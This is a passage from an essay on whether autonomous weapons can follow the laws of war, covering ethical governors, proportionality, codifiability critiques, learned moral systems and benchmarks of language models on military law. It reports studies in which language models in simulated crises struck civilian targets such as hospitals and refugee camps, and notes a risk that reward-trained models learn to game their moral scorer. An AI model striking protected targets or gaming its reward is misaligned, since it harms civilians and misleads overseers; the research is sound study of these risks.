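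Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, would have the machine decide much less. They describe the ethical governor as the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" system, which has to work out everything that is permissible. They prefer a "minimally-just" weapon with only a few clear prohibitions. People would choose the target, and the weapon would abort the strike if it unexpectedly detected a protected site, a signal of surrender or a protected symbol such as a red cross.

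Perception errors do less damage with the minimal weapon than with the governor. If the governor's classifier mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the robot may kill someone nobody had chosen to attack. If the minimal weapon fails to detect a red cross, it carries out the strike that people had already ordered, as an ordinary missile would. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the army loses a strike. A commander might become less careful if he expects the weapon to catch his mistakes, but otherwise it can only reduce civilian harm.

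The enemy could exploit the weapon's response to symbols by painting red crosses on ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a crime, that the Red Cross could help to identify false sites, and that the weapon responds only to symbols its operators did not expect. They also discuss images altered to fool a machine. One team changed stop signs so that a neural network classified every one as a speed limit, but another found that a system that locates a sign before classifying it still classified them correctly. Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that researchers need to do more tests outside the laboratory.

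The larger problem is that most civilians do not carry a protected symbol. The minimal weapon might spare a hospital with a red cross on its roof, but it would not protect the 990 civilians in the town or the farmer who fought last month and has since returned to his fields.

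## Can proportionality and military judgement be written as rules?

Even if a robot could always tell fighters from civilians and correctly predict how many of each a bomb would kill, it would still have to decide whether the civilian deaths were excessive. Many critics of the governor think no program could make this decision.

### Why "excessive" is hard to calculate

The 1977 Protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To turn this into a calculation, a programmer would need something like

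C ≤ k × M

where C is the expected civilian harm, M is the expected military advantage, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The treaty gives no way to fill in any of them. C has to combine deaths, injuries and damaged homes, so somebody must decide how many injured people count as much as one dead person. M has no natural unit. An army can count the trucks it destroys, but the trucks matter only because of what the enemy can no longer do without them. And k would be a price in civilian lives for a military gain, which governments have never agreed on.

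M also depends on the rest of the plan. Suppose three bridges cross a river, and an army wants to keep enemy tanks on the far side. Destroying one bridge achieves little if the other two stay up, but destroying the last one stops the tanks. To value a bridge, a program would therefore need information on which other bridges are standing, whether the army intends to destroy them, and whether the tanks are really coming. Several states declared when they joined the Protocol that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. A robot circling over one bridge would need information about its commander's intentions, which may change during the day.

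Lawyers deal with this by asking what a reasonable person would have decided. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign suggested the standard of a "reasonable military commander". As easy cases, it said that an army may not bomb a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In harder cases, it expected an experienced commander and a human rights lawyer to weigh military advantage against civilian harm differently. In 2003, in the case of a general who had besieged Sarajevo, the tribunal's judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties.

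This standard helps a programmer in one way, because it doesn't require a single correct answer. Two reasonable commanders can disagree, and a program would be acceptable if it stayed within the range of their answers. But nobody has written down where that range ends. A court decides from the details of each case, asking what a trained person should have noticed, and the next case may depend on a detail that no earlier one contained. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed attempts to program ethics and concluded that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional.

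### Who fills in the table?

In Arkin's prototype, a necessity score from 1 to 5 takes the place of M, four levels of collateral damage take the place of C, and the table that links them takes the place of k. The program estimates the damage, but people choose the score, the boundaries between the levels, and the table. When the governor allowed the strike that endangered the people in the taxi, it applied a judgement Arkin's team had made when they gave the convoy a score of 2.

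The law leaves a lot of room for this judgement. If the only requirement is that a more important target never has a lower limit than a less important one, there are 56 ways to assign the four damage levels to the five scores. The rule of proportionality clearly excludes a few of these, such as a table that allows high damage for every target, but it does not single out any one of them. The team's own table has a legal problem because a score of 5 removes the limit altogether, whereas in law some amount of civilian harm would be excessive for any target.

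A score can also become outdated. Suppose an officer gives a convoy of fuel trucks a score of 4 at dawn, because the enemy's tanks are almost empty. By noon the tank crews have surrendered, and the fuel hardly matters. A commander who heard the news would no longer accept many civilian deaths to destroy the convoy, but the robot would use the 4 until somebody changed it. Staff officers could update the scores all day, but then they would be making the judgements instead of the robot.

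Written scores still have an advantage over a judgement made in an officer's head. The officer has to commit to a score before the fighting starts, and investigators can later ask why he gave a fuel convoy a 4. This is a reason to make people write down their judgements, whether or not their army uses robots.

### A governor that works against its owner

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had worked as a software developer for more than a decade, rejected the whole idea in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). He thought the name was misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast can wreck itself. An ethical governor protects the enemy's civilians, sometimes at the expense of the army that owns it. His argument runs roughly like this:

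1. A governor works only if the people who build and operate it want the limit it enforces.
2. Impartial moral limits on a weapon sometimes favour the enemy.
3. An army does not want to favour the enemy.
4. So an army will not build or operate an ethical governor that works.

The necessity table makes the third step plausible, because a commander who wants to hit a particular house can raise the score instead of tampering with the code. In *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012), a German interview, Matthias gives his conditions for taking moral robots seriously. The public should be able to read the program, it should be under democratic control, and independent people should design the moral part. But publishing the code wouldn't reveal the scores, which people enter for each mission.

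Matthias gives good reasons to distrust a governor that only its owner can inspect, but he doesn't show that an effective one is impossible. Lorry owners would often earn more if their drivers went faster, yet speed limiters work, because the law requires them and inspectors check them. Armies also have some reasons of their own to spare civilians, since soldiers can go to prison for war crimes, and killing a village's children makes the rest of the village hostile.

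Matthias also claimed that rules of engagement contradict each other, citing a set of rules for Kosovo that Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies in the enemy's airspace, and Matthias took this to include airliners. The governor can handle this conflict because it tests the prohibitions first. If the robot has classified the airliner as civilian, the rule protecting civilian objects blocks the shot.

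His other complaint was that Arkin confused law with morality. This is fair as a criticism of the word "ethical". A lawful attack can be morally wrong, and a soldier may refuse to take part in one on grounds of conscience. Matthias pointed to Germans who refused orders under the Nazis and saved lives by doing so. The governor can block only what somebody has already forbidden. When the interviewers asked him to imagine that all his conditions held, he conceded that a machine might conceivably act better in war than a human being, but said this would take an alternative universe.

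### Is moral judgement codifiable?

Three American philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could never remove. They published it in 2015 as *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The legal scholar John Danaher, who examined their paper in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), set out their main argument in three lines:

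1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a complete list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has a long history. In 1979 John McDowell summarized Aristotle as holding that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". McDowell thought that however carefully a moral code was drawn up, cases would eventually arise in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement uses general principles at all. Purves and his co-authors add that even philosophers who believe in moral principles, such as John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, thought people need judgement to apply them.

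Proportionality supports the premise well. Any fixed table will give a bad answer in some cases, for instance when the fuel convoy stops mattering at noon. A programmer can add a rule for that case, as the designer of the medicine robot did for nausea, but a new case will need another rule.

The premise that machines need a code is less secure. Danaher objected that a machine might learn to judge from many examples without anybody listing the principles, or might one day copy how a human brain works. He also thought it a bad idea to claim that something is impossible in principle for artificial intelligence, because such claims "have a tendency to be disproven".

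Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show that armies should reject the governor, which was not designed to exercise moral judgement. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) likewise argues that autonomous weapons can't be full ethical agents because of the restrictions of their coding. Arkin could accept this, as he needs only a machine that makes fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do. In Danaher's invented example, a soldier with sound moral judgement, who is slow and often misreads what he sees, chooses a wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. The soldier's sound judgement would be hard to offer as a justification to the people he shoots by mistake.

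However, these percentages don't show whether the same mistake is being repeated. Soldiers make different mistakes, but if the table gives a bad answer for fuel convoys, every robot using it will give that answer every time until somebody notices. An army would therefore need to know how bad the machine's worst rule is, as well as how often the machine goes wrong on average.

### Killing for the right reasons

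Purves and his co-authors have another argument, which would apply even if somebody wrote a perfect set of rules. It can be put like this:

1. Other things being equal, it is wrong to kill in war without acting for the right reasons.
2. A machine doesn't act for reasons at all.
3. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill.

To support the first step, they imagine a racist soldier who kills out of hatred but happens to kill only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more so if a government adopted a policy of recruiting people like him. They make a similar point about a sociopathic soldier who cannot be moved by moral reasons. They think a weapon that obeys every rule is like these soldiers, because it does what is right but not because it is right.

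This explains a feeling many people have about these weapons, but it depends on the machine being the one that kills. An ordinary missile has no reasons either, and nobody objects to that, because the reasons that count belong to the person who fired it. The three philosophers answer that an autonomous weapon chooses its victims and a missile does not. Oddly, this implies that a landmine that could distinguish soldiers from civilians would have a moral defect that an ordinary mine lacks. They accept this, but they also say that such a mine would be an improvement, since it would spare civilians.

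They regard their argument as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh if the machines turned out to be much better than soldiers, so Arkin's comparison between the two still matters. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether such worries differ from those people already have about remotely controlled weapons.

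### A duty to decide in person

The philosopher Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sharkey, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann. His case rests on law and human rights more than on what machines can do. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues in effect that:

1. People have a right to life, which others may override only after a considered and informed decision that killing is legitimate in the case at hand.
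2. An automated process cannot give a case this kind of consideration.
3. So nobody may hand over to such a process the authority to start using lethal force.

He adds that the laws of war already imply this requirement, because distinction, proportionality and military necessity all call for human judgement. The principle would also cover police robots and border guards, and he suggests similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about arrest, deportation, eviction or health care.

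The reasonable-commander test supports Asaro, since it measures an attack against what a person would have decided. So does the Protocol's article on precautions, which places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the diplomats who wrote that in 1977 had officers in mind, because officers planned all attacks then. The wording shows that somebody must be answerable for an attack, but it doesn't clearly require a person to approve each shot, and Asaro wants a new treaty to make that requirement explicit.

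Asaro wants human beings to determine that lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case", but what this requires depends on what counts as a case. If a case is one death, the principle also rules out a great deal of ordinary warfare, because an artillery officer who shells a trench knows little about the men in it. If a case is one attack, a commander who sends a robot against a particular column of tanks on an empty road has arguably made the decision. The principle clearly rules out sending a robot to patrol a province for a week and kill whatever it judges to be an enemy, but it is much less clear which uses between these two examples it allows.

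### A choice no program can always get right

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), of the Technical University of Darmstadt, tried to prove that some moral choices are beyond any computer. They use variants of the trolley problem, which asks whether to switch a runaway railway trolley onto a track where it will hit fewer people. In one variant, a villain is pulling a lever to send the trolley towards some workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. The switch has rusted solid, so shooting her would be pointless, but you don't know that. A person would fail here just as a robot would, because neither would know about the rusted switch.

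In the last variant, the villain is an engineer who wrote the software for the railway switch, and she hands over the complete code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train onto the track where the men are working, and release her otherwise. The code contains everything needed to determine the right answer, but no program can find that answer for every piece of software she might have written.

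The proof rests on Alan Turing's result of 1936 about the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever:

1. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input.
2. Write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. If H's answer is "it stops", D runs for ever. Otherwise D stops.
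3. Run D on its own code. If D stops, H's answer was "it stops", so D runs for ever. If D runs for ever, H's answer was "it doesn't stop", so D stops.
4. Both possibilities contradict themselves, so H cannot exist.

The engineer could write software that moves the switch only if some other program stops. A robot that could always tell whether her software is safe could then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Englert and colleagues show that the robot still cannot always tell even if she guarantees that the software finishes quickly, because the robot has to consider every possible input.

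The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on the governor, which never has to predict the behaviour of an arbitrary program. The governor checks a finite list of true-or-false statements, then searches through weapons and release positions. If the list of positions is finite, the search always ends. The problem with the necessity table is that the answers may be wrong, even if the program reaches them reliably.

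The argument also has a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles so that whole convoys crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, read their code and destroy those that are malicious. By the theorem, the drones cannot always be right. But a drone could try one input after another and fire only if it found one that would cause a crash. It would never destroy a harmless convoy, although it might go on testing one for ever, because there would always be inputs it had not yet tried. If it had to stop after a fixed time, it would let some malicious convoys go. A governor has to avoid wrongful shots above all, and it can do that without contradicting the theorem if it sometimes holds fire when it need not.

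Englert and colleagues admit that their cases are artificial and may be rare, and they make no claim about whether humans would do better. They recommend that makers of such machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This is compatible with their theorem, because a manufacturer can write software simple enough to prove correct. Such a proof could show that a governor always follows its table, but it could not show that the table is good.

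### Armies already use rules and numbers

The rule "do not cause excessive harm" leaves whoever reads it to decide what is excessive, much as a traffic law may require drivers to take reasonable care. Programming a car to keep to the speed limit is not enough to make it drive carefully. Defenders of coded rules can point out that law consists largely of written rules, which soldiers learn from cards and lectures, but soldiers must still judge how much harm is excessive.

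Armies already use numbers to estimate civilian harm. American forces use a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which has five levels. Analysts begin with simple tables of how far each weapon's effects reach. If civilians or civilian buildings are within that distance, the analysts move to the next level and look at details such as the type of fuse and the direction of attack. At the last level, they estimate how many people will die. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill about 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary. This threshold has varied between campaigns.

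Arkin's collateral damage estimator does much the same work, and there is no good reason why a computer shouldn't do it. But the method estimates only C. The legal scholar Schmitt is optimistic about the legality of these weapons. Yet in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch, he notes that the procedure is a policy tool for deciding how senior an officer must be to approve a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. Once the number is high enough to raise a serious question, a person has to decide. The method also leaves out civilians passing through, such as people in cars on a nearby road, because planners cannot know about them in advance, though a robot overhead could do better.

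A more promising defence is that the governor never has to decide what is proportionate, because it only has to forbid attacks, and it can forbid more than the law does. An army could have its robots attack only when expected civilian harm, C, is zero. The formula then holds for any positive k and M, so the army would never need a number for military advantage. A program could follow this rule, given the perfect perception assumed here.

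A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths has to be zero, or very close to it. Suppose the army allows one expected civilian death for any convoy, thinking this is a strict limit. It is strict for an ammunition convoy on its way to a battle, but one death is too many if the trucks are carrying tents. Any limit above zero is safe only for targets that somebody has already judged to be worth that many deaths.

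A limit of zero also has drawbacks. An enemy who learned about it could protect every convoy by making one civilian ride along. Holding fire can also lead to deaths. If a truck bomb were heading for a crowded market with a hostage in the cab, a robot with this rule would let it through. The robot's owner would not normally be breaking the laws of war, but people in the market would die because of the rule.

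### How much autonomy is left?

People can weigh lives beforehand, as a middle course between setting a limit of zero and leaving the weighing to a machine. Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage by themselves, but he thought people could set a conservative maximum level of collateral damage for each type of target. In 2023, Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers published a formal model of a military device that follows the laws of war. The device applies the legal tests for an attack, but a commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage before the mission and sets limits that the device must stay within.

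ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an overview from the committee that Asaro helped to found, reports the same reply from supporters of these weapons, who say the commander remains responsible for judging proportionality because he decides when to use an autonomous weapon and which kind. Sebastian Wuschka had argued that every use of an autonomous weapon is illegal because the weapon cannot assess proportionality. A critic on Völkerrechtsblog (2015), a blog on international law, agreed that armies cannot leave this assessment to machines at present, but denied that this makes every use illegal. The critic seems to be right, since there may be no civilians to weigh when, for example, a ship's automatic gun shoots down a missile far out at sea.

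Arkin's prototype already belongs in this middle group, since people chose its scores and table. A robot with such a governor is still autonomous in the sense that nobody has to act after the launch, but it cannot revise the commander's view of what the target is worth.

How much this matters depends on how long and how widely the robot operates. If a commander sends it against an artillery battery he is watching and it arrives ten minutes later, his judgement will almost certainly still hold. But if he sends it to hunt for convoys across a district for three days, he has to guess about attacks he cannot picture, and some of his scores will be wrong by the second morning. An army could limit the area and time enough to make his guesses good, which would satisfy much of what Asaro wants. However, the robot would then add less to what a guided missile can already do.

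Alternatively, the robot could stop and ask the commander whenever the facts no longer match his assumptions, for example if it finds forty civilians where he expected none. A programmer could write that rule easily. But armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link, and a robot that cannot reach its commander would have to hold its fire or rely on his old score.

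## Would learned moral behaviour do better than programmed rules?

An officer can make decisions his orders don't cover because training and experience have taught him what to look for. If judgement comes from practice, a machine might also acquire it by practising on enough examples, and it would matter less that nobody can write proportionality down as a set of rules. Danaher raised this possibility against the argument from codifiability, and researchers have built several systems that learn moral verdicts or moral behaviour.

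Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, add two arguments for learning. First, early AI researchers tried to write the rules of intelligence in logic, but their programs could not handle the variety of the real world, whereas programs that learned from examples succeeded. Second, designers who write moral rules have to choose the principles using their own values, but they can leave more of that choice to other people by collecting many people's verdicts. The philosopher John Rawls similarly suggested in 1951 presenting many cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements.

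### A principle from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote a program that turns verdicts on single cases into a written principle. In one of their examples, Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, use it to work out when a car should take control from its driver. For each possible action, an ethicist gives a whole number for how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. In this case, the driver keeps drifting out of his lane although nothing is in the way:

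| Duty | Car takes control | Car leaves the driver alone | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The ethicist judges that the car should take control, and the program stores the last column. It starts with a principle so loose that every action counts as better than every other. It then raises the minimum difference for each duty until the principle no longer endorses any verdict the ethicist rejected. If this shuts out a verdict the ethicist accepted, the program adds an alternative set of minimums. The drifting driver, together with one who moves into a clear lane to avoid an obstacle and whom the car should leave alone, gives this principle:

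(Δlane ≥ 1) ∨ (Δlane ≥ −1 ∧ Δautonomy ≥ −1)

Here Δ is the difference between one action and the other. An action is better if it improves lane-keeping by at least 1, or if it lowers neither lane-keeping nor autonomy by more than 1. Six driving cases produce a principle with five such alternative conditions.

The Andersons tested the program's principles on 28 questions about medicine reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Five ethicists answered the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. However, 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%). On every question, the majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

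A learned principle can fit all its training cases and still fail on a new one. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and steering back would hit her. Under one of the principle's five alternatives, an action is better if it improves lane-keeping, with no other condition, so the car should take control. Under another, an action is better if it prevents harm to people, so the car should leave the driver alone. The principle therefore supports both actions. The Andersons expected more cases to refine it. Anyone can find this fault by reading the principle's five lines, which is a large advantage over most learned systems.

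GenEth also detects contradictions. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, he has to name a duty he left out or use a finer scale. That would help with the fuel convoy whose importance drops sharply at noon, because an officer who would strike it at dawn but not at noon would have to state what had changed. But the Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. That would stop machines from deciding the harder proportionality cases, on which a commander and a human rights lawyer may well disagree.

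### Verdicts from the crowd

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, learned from far more cases and produced no principle. Its developers took a language model, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text, and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Most of the judgements came from educated white Americans paid by researchers to do small online tasks. When users typed in situations, Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong, although nobody had written a rule about bears.

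Delphi matched the crowd's verdict on 92.8% of the cases it had not seen. GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, scored 79.5% when given no examples. Trained on only 0.1% of the data, Delphi reached 86.9%. These figures measure agreement with the people who supplied the judgements, so a prejudice they shared would count as a correct answer.

Jiang and colleagues looked for such prejudices by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% of the roughly 8,000 resulting statements. It did so most often for the poor and for people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East, and never because of gender or sexual orientation. A military robot would be likely to meet the kinds of people most affected by these errors. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as acceptable, though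 many people there find it offensive.

More worrying for a weapon, the queries that Delphi got wrong in its public demonstration included "mass genocide for greater good". Its developers concede that unusual queries, such as one about genocide that creates jobs, sometimes lead it to make mistakes people rarely make. Judging proportionality also means deciding whether a benefit justifies a harm, and a system that can go wrong on genocide is poorly suited to this. *A word on machine ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) is a rebuttal of the project, and critics wanted the field to concentrate on nearer uses in which it is easy to hold somebody to account.

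The developers improved Delphi by collecting new judgements on queries it had got wrong and training it on them, which cut its failures on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. A programmer would have corrected a written rule by editing it, but Delphi's developers had to find the errors, choose new examples and check whether the training had worked.

### Behaviour that earns a reward

While GenEth and Delphi learn to judge actions, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained language models to choose their own actions in a repeated game called the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or to betray each other. Typically, each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperative partner scores 5 and the partner gets nothing.

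A player who cares only about points is tempted to betray. The researchers added a moral term to the reward, which *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) sets out as

R = R_game + α × R_action

R_game is the score from the game, R_action is a moral judgement of what the model did, and α (alpha) sets how much that judgement counts. Suppose R_action is −1 for betraying a partner who cooperates, and 0 otherwise. In a single round with a cooperating partner, betrayal earns 5 − α and cooperation earns 3, so cooperation earns more only if α is greater than 2. The designer has to choose α, just as somebody has to choose how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify.

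The trained model carried its moral behaviour over to similar games. According to *MoralReason* (2025), however, the training and test games are too alike to prove that the behaviour generalises. A model that has learned not to betray a partner in one points game may not apply that lesson outside points games.

The 2026 work judges the model's reasoning instead of its action, using a second language model to score the reasoning from 0 to 4. The score includes a penalty for trying to game it. But nobody has checked these scores against human moral judgements, so the training might teach the first model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not people would judge it morally sound.

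### When the action kills

A model that learns from rewards has to do the wrong thing, often many times, before the penalties change its behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player loses a few points when betrayed. Nobody would let a robot learn by shooting civilians, so an army would have to train it in simulation, where the programmers already know who is a civilian. The robot would then learn how to act when people are correctly labelled, but it would not have those labels in a real village.

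Learning from recorded cases avoids this problem, but it requires a verdict on each case, and verdicts on lethal force are disputed. Delphi's developers could settle whether it is rude to ignore a phone call by asking enough Americans, but that method cannot settle whether a strike on a village in another country was lawful. Military lawyers would be better judges, but an army would pick its own, and the training data would not show their disagreements. Armies also often never find out who died in an attack, so some records would repeat the mistakes of the original decisions.

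The people who ignore phone calls are also not trying to fool Delphi, whereas an enemy would try to fool a weapon. Fighters who learn a written rule can exploit it, for example by meeting in cemeteries, but the weapon's owner also knows the rule and can expect this. With a learned system, the enemy may discover by trial and error that the robot ignores men carrying ladders, and the owner may not know about this weakness.

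The 1977 Protocol obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. A lawyer who reviews the governor can read its list of prohibitions and notice that none of them covers dams. If she reviews a system like Delphi, she finds 11 billion numbers. She can still test it, but as with the governor, that would take thousands of varied cases. Retraining the system may change its behaviour anywhere, so she would have to repeat the tests, whereas after an edit to a written rule she would at least know where to look.

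Even a rule-based weapon would not be fully readable. On a real robot, engineers would almost certainly train the classifier that supplies the governor's λ on examples, so the lawyer could read how the weapon uses the label "combatant" but not how it assigns it.

### The defence of rules that people can read

In *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics*, Tyler Cook gives two reasons to prefer written rules. People can better predict what a machine will do if they wrote its decision procedure, and they can examine afterwards how it reached a decision. His reasons fit the governor well, since the governor reports which constraint blocked each shot.

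He answers several worries about this approach. People disagree about which moral theory is true, but they need only find principles they can agree on, as they do to live with each other. A theory may require more calculation than any computer can do, but a simpler procedure might come close enough. The machine's predictability would then depend on the procedure, since people would know little about what to expect if it matched the theory only half the time.

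Cook spends the most time on an objection inspired by the philosopher Julia Annas. We would doubt the wisdom of a person who looked up every moral decision in a book, as if it were a computer manual. Cook accepts that this matters if the goal is a wise machine. But he thinks a manual is enough for a machine that only has to get fairly uncontroversial questions right, and he would leave the difficult questions to people.

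This argument supports only part of the governor. The ban on bombing hospitals is about as uncontroversial as a rule of war can be, but the table that weighs military necessity against civilian harm is controversial. Cook himself thinks that doubts about whether ethics can be codified are especially plausible when a weapon makes life-or-death decisions.

### Written principles with learned parts

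In *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, Song and Yeung (2022) propose combining several written moral principles with a learned component that estimates the quantities they need, such as how likely an outcome is. The principles include one that maximises total welfare, one that accepts any good-enough outcome, and one that forbids certain acts. An investigator can later see which principle the machine applied and what estimates it used, but not how it arrived at those estimates.

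The Andersons had earlier proposed learning the priorities between duties. Song and Yeung object that if a machine-learning system sets the priorities, people can no longer see them, and the system may copy prejudices from its data. Song and Yeung avoid these problems by having the machine apply a principle only if the information it needs is available or easy to calculate.

They admit that this can go badly wrong, for example if an autonomous weapon applies the welfare principle and sacrifices a small group of civilians to save a larger group of soldiers. They think this is unlikely because the calculation is usually too complex, but if so, better sensors and faster computers would make it more likely. An army that improved its intelligence could end up with a weapon that sacrifices civilians to save soldiers, though nobody had decided that it should.

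Jiang and colleagues tried another combination, a hybrid that breaks a query such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts from ten written moral principles. It then looks for the set of verdicts that conflict least with one another and discards the rest. Since a written principle supplies only some of the verdicts, the others could in theory override it. A rule such as the ban on attacking hospitals is much safer as an absolute prohibition, like those in the governor.

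### Language models and the laws of war

Current language models have been trained on treaties, military manuals and arguments about both, and several recent tests measure how well they recall and apply the laws of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, which three language models drafted from the official texts and people checked. The 20 models with reported results scored between 81.1% and 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

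One question is about a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can give this answer without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive, as a robot would have to do.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what models do when nobody is quizzing them on the law. One model played all six countries in a simulated crisis over 14 turns. In each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the possible targets were civilian, among them a hospital and a refugee camp. Each of three models played 30 simulations:

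| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% |

GPT-4o tied for first in the test by Johns and colleagues, with 95.4%, so knowing the rule evidently didn't ensure that it followed the rule. The comparison is a little unfair, because a simulation contains up to 252 actions, and even Llama's strikes on civilians made up only about 1.4% of them. But an attack on a refugee camp is still a crime, even if it follows many diplomatic messages.

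The average expected civilian harm from strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, also rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A table like the governor's doesn't drift in this way, because its limits stay the same throughout a mission. Drinkall used publicly available models, and he doesn't claim his results predict how versions adapted for the military would behave.

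Reasoning about particular situations seems to be harder for models than recalling rules. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports overall accuracies between 33.9% and 57.7% in a pilot test on human rights law, which is a different body of law.

The test closest to a commander's work is *WARBENCH*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026). They turned real conflicts since 1945 into 136 scenarios with the names removed, and asked nine models for a plan of action. Three language models marked each plan against checklists written by military law experts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where a legal constraint applied. The large models that anyone can download scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small ones between 31.0% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on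 protected sites 27%.

Only the small models could fit on a robot. Running on a gaming laptop, they took about half a minute per decision, and compressing them to save time and memory made them worse, with one model's score falling from 31.0% to 7.5%. The models that did well need a connection to a data centre. Jamming can cut that connection, which would leave the robot with a model that breaks the law more often than it obeys it.

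The models also handled conflicting information badly. When Li's team contradicted 40% of the tactical details with other reports, the best model's decision quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version and carry on. The governor's certainty threshold is at least meant to stop a robot from doing this.

Written rules helped the learned systems. Li and colleagues compared the models' marking with that of human experts on 27 cases. Models with the checklists agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time, compared with 71.1% without them. Models that wrote out their reasoning before deciding also complied more often, by 3.8 percentage points on average.

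The marking is a weak point, however. All three models that marked the plans for legal compliance were also being tested, and two of them were among the strongest. The markers' error rate of about 11% is larger than the gap between first and third place, so the ranking at the top is uncertain, though taking the majority verdict of the three should remove some of the errors.

### Three ways to handle the funeral

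Suppose an army builds three weapons to handle a scene like the 2006 funeral, with fighters standing in rows. The first uses the governor's written rule about cultural landmarks. The second uses a classifier trained on thousands of past images, each with a military lawyer's verdict of "fire" or "hold fire". The third is a hybrid that fires only if the written rule and the classifier both permit it. All three have an order to attack groups of enemy soldiers.

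| Scene | Written rule | Trained classifier | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burial in a cemetery on the map | Holds fire | Probably holds fire | Holds fire |
| Burial in a cemetery missing from the map | Fires | Probably holds fire | Probably holds fire |
| Mourners on the road afterwards | Fires | Depends on the lawyers' verdicts | Depends on the lawyers' verdicts |
| Fighters lining up before an attack | Fires | May hold fire | May hold fire |
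| Gunman shooting from behind a gravestone | Holds fire | May fire | Holds fire |

Unlike the rule, the classifier doesn't need the map, because it can pick up signs of a burial that nobody thought to list. But if most of its images of men in rows came from training camps, it may have learned to label rows of men "fire". It may also have learned to recognise gravestones instead of funerals. It would then repeat the rule's mistake on the road, and nobody could read the classifier to see why.

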